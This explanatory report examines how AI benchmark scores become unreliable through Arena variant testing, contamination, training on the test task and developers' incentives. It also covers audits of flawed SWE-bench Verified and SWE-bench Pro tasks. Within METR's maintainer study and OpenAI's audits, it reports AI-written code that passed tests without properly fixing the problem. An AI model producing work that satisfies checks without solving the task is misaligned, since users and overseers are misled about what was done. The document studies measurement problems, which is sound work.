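The questions are useful because people repeat them. Of the questions that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3 per cent came up again word for word in January. To estimate the advantage, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of Arena data in the training material. They then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users:

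| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on the college-level test MMLU fell slightly. The experiment shows that such data can produce large gains on similar questions without improving performance on a different test. It does not show how many rating points the data would bring on the Arena because, as LMArena pointed out, ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge rather than human votes.

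Singh and colleagues also found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. Retiring models can distort a ranking when the mix of questions changes. A model retired while most questions were in English keeps its rating from those contests, even if it would have done well on the Russian and Chinese questions that came later. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the ranking of the others.

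### The current rules

The Arena has since changed some of its rules. In 2025 it planned to mark a new model's score as provisional only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), since September 2025 the Arena has instead marked the score of every model first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model receives enough new votes. It also keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had recommended.

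Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* contains a rule that would have caught the Maverick substitution. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested.

Developers may still test multiple variants, "subject to our system's constraints", and receive the results privately. They may also withdraw a variant before testing ends. Singh and colleagues had asked the Arena to publish every private score permanently and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. The current rules include neither measure, so readers still cannot tell whether a score is a developer's only attempt or the best of 27. The Arena also shares conversation data with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve.

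LMArena now sells an evaluation service to the AI labs it ranks, as well as to other businesses. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported in June that annualised revenue had reached $100 million, eight months after the service launched. When it announced the service in *New Product*, LMArena promised to evaluate all models by the same method, "with no preferential treatment".

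### When nobody knows how many variants there were

Most leaderboards use fixed questions instead of votes, and outsiders rarely know how many variants a developer tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore calculate how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before its model's published lead over a competitor stopped being good evidence that any of them was better than the competitor.

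The inflation depends on how similar the variants are. As with Baidu's ImageNet entries, near-copies mostly get the same questions right by luck, so each extra one adds little inflation. But on the Arena, different people question each copy, so even Cohere's identical models got different ratings.

To put this into numbers, Yang and Chen assume the worst case, in which all k variants are exactly as good as the competitor. They split each variant's lead into a random part G that all the variants share and a separate random part. If ρ is the correlation between the variants' scores, and scores have a standard deviation of 1, the chance that the best variant leads by more than m is

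P(best lead > m) = E[1 − Φ((m − G)/√(1 − ρ))^k]

Φ is the bell-curve probability from the ImageNet calculation, raised to the power k because all k separate parts must be small for every lead to stay below m. E averages over the shared part. As ρ approaches 1, the variants become nearly identical and k has less and less effect. For a range of plausible correlations, Yang and Chen find that 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 unrelated ones.

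ρ is hard to estimate because it depends on how the questions are weighted and what is treated as random. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems. The variants' results had a correlation of about 0.90 across all the questions together, but only 0.46 when the two benchmark scores were averaged with equal weight, as on the leaderboard Yang and Chen were studying. The correlation was lower because the variants agreed less on GSM8K, which accounted for about 91 per cent of the random variation in the average. MMLU has over ten times as many questions, so its score contains much less chance error. When Yang and Chen treated whole MMLU subjects as the random units instead of single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92.

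They then examined the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, which ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks. Using question-by-question results for 395 models, they tested 394 claims that one model was better than the next in the ranking. A lead has to exceed about 1.64 standard errors to pass the usual one-sided 5 per cent test. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, and 391 of the 394 claims failed the test even without correcting for hidden variants.

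When so many models score within one range, neighbours in the ranking are bound to be close. The result means that chance alone had made almost all of the one-place differences unreliable, whether or not anyone had reported selectively. The first model may still be better than the hundredth, and two neighbours may still differ even if a test fails to show it.

Hidden selection matters more for the few clear leads. The top model led by 2.61 standard errors. If its hidden variants had correlations of 0.42 to 0.56, that lead would remain convincing with up to 13 to 17 variants, but not with 27. With 27, the correlation would need to be at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other estimates. Yang and Chen took the number 27 from Meta's tests on the Arena and do not allege that anyone on the Open LLM Leaderboard hid variants. Their guarantee covers only variants that a developer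 chose before seeing any scores, not variants designed in response to earlier results.

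## Why do developers train for the test even when no rule is broken?

Selective reporting relies on differences between finished models, but a developer can also raise a score earlier, by choosing training data with the benchmark in mind. Most ways of doing this break no rule, and some are ordinary product work.

### Contamination and training on the test task

Researchers agree that contamination spoils a test, and it helped end the use of SWE-bench Verified, a leading coding benchmark. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) introduced the term "training on the test task" for any practice that draws on knowledge of a test during training without using its questions.

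Examples appear in developers' own technical reports. From late 2023, the developers of Qwen and Olmo mixed instructions and answers into the text their models first learned from. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering. Google's Gemma team and Meta's Llama 3 team used benchmark results to choose between mixtures of training data, so the tests influenced these models even if nobody wrote any test-like questions.

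Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard any of this as malpractice. People want models that answer questions, and a model that has only learned to continue web pages does this badly. They compare the practice to altitude training. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is at 2,340 metres. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and athletes came to see it as an excellent way to train.

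A ban on training for the test task would also be very hard to enforce. Commercial developers keep their training data secret. Even an inspector who could read all of it would have to decide whether a developer had included a collection of school maths problems to raise a benchmark score or to make the model better at maths, and the developer may have intended both.

Checks for contamination are easier, and some developers publish them. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports a search for shared text, near-duplicates and shared meaning between 1,535 training tasks and 3,251 benchmark items. Those items include three versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests the command-line skills that the training tasks are meant to teach. A check like this can establish that no training task copies a test item, but not whether the tasks resemble the test, as they are designed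 to.

### A fresh copy of a maths test

By 2024 many researchers suspected that models had memorised GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues investigated this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) by building a new test on the same pattern, much as Recht and colleagues had done for ImageNet. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, commissioned people to write it without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones of similar difficulty. Other workers solved every problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded those where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 passed this and later checks and became GSM1k.

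The comparison is valid only if GSM8K and GSM1k are equally hard. When workers tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five, they were right 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. People working for 15 minutes solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems. Two older models that could not have trained on GSM8K also did about equally well on both tests.

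The largest drops on the new problems were about 8 percentage points. Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, as did several little-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. For a model that is right about 80 per cent of the time, the gap between two tests of this size has a standard error of about 1.6 points. An 8-point drop is far too large to be chance. A 2-point drop in a single model is weak evidence, and a consistent drop across a family of models is stronger.

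Memorisation seems to explain part of the pattern. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.6. But the models with large gaps could still do maths. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which is over 25 times its size. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a gap. Zhang and his co-authors thought it unlikely that Mistral had cleaned the training data for that model alone, so they leaned towards thinking that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test.

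### What equal preparation does to a lead

A fresh test like GSM1k cannot expose training on the test task. To measure its effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took 56 base models (models that have not yet had the extra training that makes a chatbot) and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. They then fitted the equation

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

C is the amount of computing used in training, c is the point at which models begin to beat guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models trained with the same amount of computing. That lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

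The researchers then gave every model the same short extra training, known as fine-tuning, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models gained a lot from the training and the newer ones little, as one would expect if the newer ones had already had similar practice. The researchers also recreated the gap by fine-tuning a group of older models, which then beat copies without the extra training by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K.

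Another experiment suggests that memorised answers were not the main cause. The benchmarks ARC and HellaSwag normally score a model by which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without listing the options. Newer models had no real lead in this format. When the researchers listed the options, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. When they stopped listing the options on MMLU, the lead there shrank to 0.8 points. Much of the apparent gain in knowledge was therefore skill with the multiple-choice format.

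People who use a model without fine-tuning it still benefit from any maths training it has had. Some progress also remained after the adjustment, since Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B and was far cheaper to run. But a lead that disappears once a rival model is briefly fine-tuned is weak evidence of a better underlying model.

### When the same question turns up in other words

Some overlap between training data and a test is hard to classify as either contamination or training on the test task. One item in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The published training data of Olmo 3, an open model, contains a different function that does the same job. This overlap could have arisen without copying, because programmers often write this function.

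Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call such examples semantic duplicates. An example counts if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, whatever its wording. They searched 1 per cent of the text used in Olmo 3's initial training and all the data from its later training. Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, and so did 76 per cent of the problems they took from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Developers' usual filters look mostly for shared strings of text, and none removed more than 6.5 per cent of these duplicates. The search also found at least 49.5 per cent of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word in the later training data, an error the Olmo team has since fixed.

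To estimate the effect on scores, the researchers used MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries. They fine-tuned three models on data that included reworded versions of half of MuSR's questions, at a rate meant to match what they had found in Olmo's data. Accuracy on the other half was 10 to 11 points higher than with clean training. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve, so the researchers call the gains "shallow generalization".

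Two details weaken this result. Olmo 3 scored 28 per cent on the related detective puzzles, barely above the 24 per cent it would get by guessing, so that comparison could easily have missed a real improvement. In addition, *soft contamination*, an earlier version of the study, explains that the contamination rate came from a different benchmark, MBPP, whose simple exercises are common everywhere, and that the researchers had found no duplicates of MuSR.

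The earlier version also considers the objection that generalising beyond common tasks may not matter if developers can bring all of those tasks into training. It accepts covering every common task as a valid aim, but calls for developers to say openly that they are pursuing it. It also warns against reading the work as a debunking of language models, since in its view the gains are partly shallow but not illusory.

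### A race with no stopping point

Developers might be expected to tire of preparing for tests once everyone does it. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, use game theory to explain why they may not. In their model, each developer has an AI model with a hidden capability θ, which the developers know and the leaderboard's organiser does not. Each chooses an amount of effort e to spend on benchmark-specific training. The score v(θ, e) depends on both, and the developer's payoff is

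payoff = reward for rank − cost of e

An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no developer could do better by changing only its own effort.

Suppose Ada's model would score 70 without special preparation and Ben's would score 69. First place is worth 10, second place is worth nothing, each extra point costs 1, and Ada wins ties. If neither spends anything, Ben can take first place by spending slightly more than 1, which leaves him almost 9 ahead. Ada can then retake the lead for a tiny sum, and Ben can respond. Ben won't spend more than 10, because he would lose money even if he won, but this limit doesn't produce a stable outcome. If Ada spends 9 and reaches 79, Ben gives up and spends nothing. Ada would then rather spend nothing too, which returns them to the start.

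Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this. When ties do not favour the weaker model, an outcome can be stable only if nobody spends anything and overtaking the next model up always costs at least as much as the extra reward. Overtaking Ada costs Ben 1 and earns him 10, so the condition fails. If Ada led by 10 points, or if first place were worth only 1, Ben would have no reason to start spending.

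Their proof assumes that each developer settles on a definite amount of effort. If both may choose at random, the example has an equilibrium. Ada makes no effort one time in ten and otherwise picks any amount between 0 and 9 with equal probability. Ben also makes no effort one time in ten and otherwise picks any amount between 1 and 10 with equal probability. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Together they put in effort worth 9 on average for a prize worth 10, and Ben's weaker model comes first 49.5 per cent of the time.

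The pressure to train for the test is greatest where a small gain in score brings a large gain in reward. If only first place wins a prize, the pressure falls mostly on the leading developers, while rewards that fall gradually with rank make it weaker and more widely spread. Chen and colleagues also expect strong pressure on tests where scores are close together, either because every leading model does well, as on MMLU, or because a new test is so hard that they all do badly. Their model of developers' incentives leaves out noisy scores and uncertainty about rivals. They also assume that preparation has no value beyond improving rank, which is too harsh when the preparation teaches maths that customers want.

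### Giving every model the same preparation

The proposed remedy, tune-before-test, resembles letting every runner train at altitude. The organiser fine-tunes all submitted models on the same benchmark-specific data and only then scores them. Developers may still prepare privately, but Chen and colleagues show that it pays less under three conditions:

1. With equal preparation, a more capable model scores higher.
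2. Further training brings smaller and smaller gains, and scores level off.
3. As the target score rises, the extra training that a weaker model needs to keep up with a stronger one does not shrink.

They checked these conditions on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, using size as a stand-in for capability. One of their tests was Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. With no shared preparation, a developer needed only 18 extra training steps, of eight examples each, to change the ranking. After the organiser had trained every model for 3,000 steps, a developer would need at least 384,668 steps to do so.

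This is because scores on the fitted curves rise with the logarithm of 1 plus the number of steps. The first 18 steps therefore raise the score as much as about 54,000 more steps would after 3,000. The curves also differ between models, which can raise that figure further. In the earlier example, Ben stops trying once overtaking Ada would cost him more than 10.

The figure of 384,668 steps comes from fitted curves, and nobody ran that much training to check it. The experiment also compared models from a single family, which Chen and colleagues assumed had received about the same preparation. Rival companies' models have been prepared differently, so the shared training has larger differences to even out.

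*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) tested the method more widely, on 24 benchmarks and 61 models from six families. It measured how well each pair of benchmarks agreed using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Giving every model the same preparation raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks then agreed on which of two models was better 88 per cent of the time on average, up from 76 per cent. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

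Rankings could agree and still all be wrong, for example if fine-tuning merely favoured models that were easy to fine-tune. This is less likely because base models that were better at predicting ordinary text before any fine-tuning also tended to rank higher on the benchmarks afterwards, with an average τ of 0.78.

Giving every model the same preparation is difficult in practice. Zhang and colleagues had to produce 1,464 fine-tuned models, even though none of the originals had more than 14 billion parameters. Many newer benchmarks come without training data. The most serious problem is that some commercial developers do not readily let outsiders fine-tune their models, and an organiser cannot give equal preparation to a model it can only send questions to. Zhang and colleagues reply that those developers are at fault, but a leaderboard without their models would be of little use to their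 customers. Those customers may also want to know how a model performs as sold, and the ordinary score is the right one for that purpose.

### Tasks as voters

Organisers who cannot fine-tune models can still choose how to combine scores. Many benchmarks consist of dozens of tasks. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat these benchmarks as elections in which each task is a voter who ranks the models from best to worst. Training a model on a task's data is like bribing that voter to put the model at the top of the ballot. They then ask how many voters a developer would have to bribe to win.

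How much developers gain from training for the test depends on the voting rule that turns task scores into a ranking. An average is easy to manipulate because one task can contribute a large gain. Suppose the leader averages 66 over ten tasks and a challenger averages 60, so the challenger trails by 60 points in total. If the challenger scores 20 on one task, training on that task alone could raise its score there to 100, a gain of 80 points, which would put it ahead. Under a median, only the middle of a model's scores counts, so the challenger has to lift enough separate tasks above the leader's median. Under pairwise majority, a winner must match or beat each rival on at least half the tasks. Mean win rate is the share of models that a model matches or beats on each task, averaged over all tasks, so a large win on one task counts no more than a narrow one.

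Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks each model on two leaderboards would need to train on to reach first place. One leaderboard was MMLU as run by HELM, an evaluation project that began at Stanford University, with 22 models and 57 subjects. The other was BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks, with 4,507 models. The table gives the result for the median model as a share of all tasks.

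| How the leaderboard combines tasks | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 28% | 54% |
| Median score | 40% | 50% |
| Pairwise majority | 51% | 50% |
| Mean win rate | 78% | 92% |

Models already near the top need training on fewer subjects to take first place. When the 22 models on MMLU are ranked by mean score, three of them (14 per cent) could take first place with training on at most five subjects, including the leader, which needs none. When they are ranked by mean win rate, only the leader (5 per cent) qualifies.

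The researchers also proved that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate. Roughly, this means that no known method solves every possible case quickly. That doesn't necessarily protect a real leaderboard, because the proof concerns the worst possible cases of any size, and a real leaderboard is one particular case, usually a small one. BIG-Bench Hard has 24 tasks and therefore about 17 million possible sets, few enough for a computer to try them all. Gordienko and colleagues found exact answers for every model with standard optimisation software. A cheater could also settle for a set that takes little effort, even if not the least, or train on every task.

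They exaggerate the danger by assuming that training on a task brings a perfect score and never harms performance on other tasks, but they understate it by assuming that such training never helps on other tasks. All of MMLU's 57 subjects use the same multiple-choice format, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practice with this format raised scores across several benchmarks. A developer who trains a model to take multiple-choice exams can therefore raise its scores in all 57 subjects at once, and mean win rate offers little defence against that.

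HELM used mean win rate at first but moved to mean scores for a new leaderboard in 2025, partly because a model's win rate depends on which other models are listed.

### Skills that nobody tests

Besides harming the ranking, preparation for a test may take effort away from everything the test leaves out. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a setting with no contamination, where a score reflects a model's true accuracy on each tested task. The organiser knows only some of the tasks that matter to society and publishes a fixed set of them. The developer, who may know of others, trains for the published ones.

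In a simplified version of their mathematics, eight skills matter equally and the test covers four. A model's performance on each skill equals the capacity its developer gives that skill, and the squares of the eight capacities must add up to 1. A developer who spreads capacity evenly over all eight skills gets 0.35 on each, and so 0.35 on the test. A developer who spreads it evenly over only the four tested skills gets 0.50 on the test but averages 0.25 over all eight. Specialising therefore raises the test score by 41 per cent and lowers the model's overall value by 29 per cent.

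Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published test can rule this out if it omits something. Their proof shows that a harmful case always exists, but it doesn't show that every incomplete test does harm. Their experiment uses data from 48 AI systems on the exam MMLU-Pro, but it simulates developers instead of observing real ones.

The expected damage depends on whether skills compete for a model's capacity. The results of Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt suggest that they often do not. Once models had been prepared equally, a single underlying factor accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in scores across 24 benchmarks, so models that were good at one thing were mostly good at the rest. But these were all established language benchmarks, which cover skills that developers have reasons to train for.

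*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models in programming languages that almost nobody uses, which Sharma and Chopra chose partly because training for them would make no economic sense. Five models available in spring 2026 were given the same 80 problems in these languages and in ordinary ones. The best models solved all of them in Python. In the obscure languages, the best result was 11 per cent, and no model solved anything in one language whose programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. But these languages are also awkward by design and rare on the web, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of developers' neglect from the effects of difficulty and lack of data.

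For skills that do matter, Truong and colleagues recommend drawing the test tasks at random from a private pool. A developer who cannot predict the questions has reason to prepare broadly, provided it believes that the neglected skills might come up. However, each round of testing reveals part of the pool, and using more tasks per round makes scores steadier but reveals more of it. If the organiser never adds to the pool, developers eventually learn what is in it and train for that.

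## What did a leading coding benchmark still measure when it was abandoned?

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks it had helped create. Developers had used the benchmark for eighteen months to show how well their models write software. The tasks and their solutions came from public code that developers also train their models on, and some of the tests rejected correct answers.

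### One task from start to finish

The original SWE-bench (2023) contains problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code changes that fixed them. One example in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) comes from SymPy, a library for doing algebra. A user reported that the function kernS, which turns text into a formula, crashed when given "(2*x)/(x-1)". The function had tried to read a variable called kern before giving it a value.

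An agent receives this report and a copy of the project from before the fix. It has to find the function, work out when kern has no value, and edit the code. For example, it could move the line that reads kern into the part of the function that sets kern.

A program then runs two kinds of hidden test. The first kind fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. In this example, kernS must turn the text into the formula 2x/(x − 1). The second kind passed before the change and must still pass, to check that the agent hasn't broken something else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

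This grader can understate a model's ability by failing a correct change, or overstate it by passing a faulty one. The SymPy test tries only one formula, so it would pass code that treated that formula as a special case and still crashed on similar ones.

### Tests that fail correct code

In 2024 OpenAI was mainly worried that scores were too low. For example, in one task, a user had noticed that a function in scikit-learn, a machine learning library, ignored a setting called "copy". To pass, an agent's code had to display a warning that the setting was going away, using the exact words the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not see.

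OpenAI had 93 programmers screen 1,699 tasks for such problems. Three people checked each task, and OpenAI removed it if any of them raised a serious objection. This eliminated 68.3 per cent of the tasks and left about 540, of which 500 became SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored 16 per cent on the original benchmark and 33.2 per cent on the new one. The new set had a smaller share of long tasks, which explains part of the increase. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed unfair ones.

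The screening missed many flawed tasks. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the top score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months before the withdrawal. To find out whether the models or the tasks were at fault, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

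They found serious flaws in 82 of these tasks (59.4 per cent). In 49 of them, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool show type information, and the tests tried to load a new function named get_annotation. The description never mentioned that name, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked features that the description left out. One SymPy task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. The remaining seven had other flaws.

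Those 82 tasks are 16 per cent of the benchmark, more than the 5 to 10 per cent that the research group Epoch AI had estimated, as its *SWE-bench Verified* notes. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Their tests can be passed, since o3 passed them consistently, but they could be too easy. OpenAI looked only at tasks that a model often failed, so it was likely to find unfair tests but not lenient ones.

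### Fixes that models remembered

OpenAI also found contamination, which can raise scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for a task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, required an option called edit_only that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added such an option around version 4.1, which suggests that the model was using information from its training data.

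To look for memorised material more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the official fix and 15 turns to draw details out of the other model. It used a further model to rate how much the answers revealed, and another to check whether GPT-5's prompts had revealed too much in the strongest cases. OpenAI's staff then reviewed those cases by hand.

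All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the ID number of another Django task, produced the corrected rule for checking usernames and the exact lines of the file where it belonged. The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is less clear. The model quoted several lines of code and a comment word for word, but those lines were in the project until the fix deleted them, so it could have learned them from an old copy without seeing the fix.

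OpenAI published examples but not how many tasks each model remembered, so the effect on scores is unknown. Anthropic had a Claude model estimate how likely each solution was to be memorised, based on signs such as copied code and comments. According to *Section 6*, an online summary of the capabilities chapter in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model's gains on SWE-bench remained however strictly Anthropic filtered out suspect tasks. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but such a filter may miss a model that writes its own code and remembers only that the code needs an option called edit_only.

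### What 80.9 per cent means

A score of 80.9 per cent is about 405 solved tasks out of 500. If nobody could solve the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6 per cent, and a model with 80.9 would have solved 97 per cent of the 418 others. But some models do solve flawed tasks, by guessing what the tests require, by fixing more than the description asks for, or by remembering. The more flawed tasks a model has solved, the fewer sound ones it needs to reach the same score:

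| Flawed tasks solved | Share of the other 418 tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 31 | 89% |
| 82 | 77% |

Models with quite different levels of ability could therefore get the same score. The six-point rise before the withdrawal amounts to only 30 tasks, so it could have come entirely from models passing more of the flawed tasks. OpenAI concluded that improvements on the benchmark "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real software development. Its evidence shows that this could be true of small gains, but not that it was true of the six-point rise.

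Later scores confirm that most of the flawed tasks were solvable. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) reported a score of 95.5 per cent for Claude Mythos 5. That leaves about 23 failures, so the model passed at least 59 of the 82 flawed tasks. The score alone does not show how much of this came from inferring what a project's developers wanted, which is a useful skill at work, and how much came from remembering what they did.

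### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Passing the tests is usually not enough to get code into a real project. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, must also review and accept it. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often maintainers would accept solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks.

METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects: scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. The changes covered 95 tasks, and most had passed the hidden tests. The main analysis counted any change that failed the tests as rejected.

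Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human-written changes, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent. METR treated this as the best result anyone could expect and divided the models' acceptance rates by it. A model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50 per cent.

On average, the acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the automatic score, or 24.2 points below after adjustment. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58 per cent of tasks, while maintainers accepted their work on about 23 per cent, or 33 per cent after adjustment.

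METR's standard error for the adjusted gap, 2.7 points, leaves out the uncertainty in the human baseline. That baseline, 68 per cent, is based on only 47 changes and has a standard error of about 7 points. The gap would still be large if the baseline were one standard error lower (61 per cent, giving a gap of about 20 points) or higher (75 per cent, giving about 27).

Some of the rejected changes did not fix the reported problem, or broke other code. Others worked but were too long or did not follow the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found more cases where its code passed without properly fixing the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

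The maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had wrongly failed a valid change. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but METR did not pick these changes at random, and OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that a model often failed. A maintainer may also reject a change for poor style even if the test it failed was unfair, so the result is weak evidence that the tests were fair.

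METR thought that better instructions might fix many of the problems, and did not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises. The models also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, well before those that scored 95 per cent. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use, and may have recognised some of the human-written changes. METR found signs that acceptance was improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but called this evidence weak because it depended on which models were included.

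The study concerns what a test score means for someone who wants to use the code. Even a benchmark with no contamination or unfair tests would overstate a model's usefulness if its tests ignored things maintainers care about.

### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks involve larger changes across several files. According to the software company Verdent, SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, of which 731 are public, 858 are held out and 276 are in a private set. Memorisation seemed less of a problem with SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI found some contamination, but no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

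The top score on this benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. By July 2026, OpenAI had audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the public set. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent of the public set. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

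Many of the flaws were familiar, such as tests for unstated details and descriptions that left out requirements. Some descriptions pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. These flaws tend to make scores too low. But this audit also found tests that checked too little, so incomplete work could pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the public tasks (about 69), and the agents and researcher did so in 4.1 per cent (30).

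These errors do not simply cancel out. The top model's score of 80.3 per cent means it passed about 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound ones, so it must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Even if those included all 69 tasks with lenient tests, at least 36 had other flaws. The score may count some incomplete work as passes and some correct solutions as failures.

OpenAI blamed both benchmarks' reuse of material from public projects. Programmers write problem reports for colleagues who can ask questions, and they write tests to check one particular change. Neither the reports nor the tests were meant to define a task that a stranger could solve with whichever valid approach they chose.

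Despite these flaws, the two benchmarks ranked models in the same order. Anthropic's system card listed both scores for five models in June 2026:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95% | 80% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 54.2% |

Four of the five models come from one company, and the two benchmarks share a method and many of its faults, so their agreement is limited evidence. But Claude Fable 5 also beat Claude Opus 4.8, by 29.3 per cent to 13.4, on the hardest part of FrontierCode, whose tasks were written by maintainers. SWE-bench Verified apparently still separated much better models from worse ones months after OpenAI had dropped it, but it was no longer much use for comparing close rivals. The half-point gap between Mythos 5 and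 Fable 5 amounts to two or three tasks, and the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

### What developers report now

By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both dropped SWE-bench from their main results tables. The coding tests in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* are newer versions of FrontierCode (the model scores 49.1 per cent) and FrontierSWE (69.9). The coding table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench, DeepSWE and a set of OpenAI's own database tasks, which outsiders cannot check.

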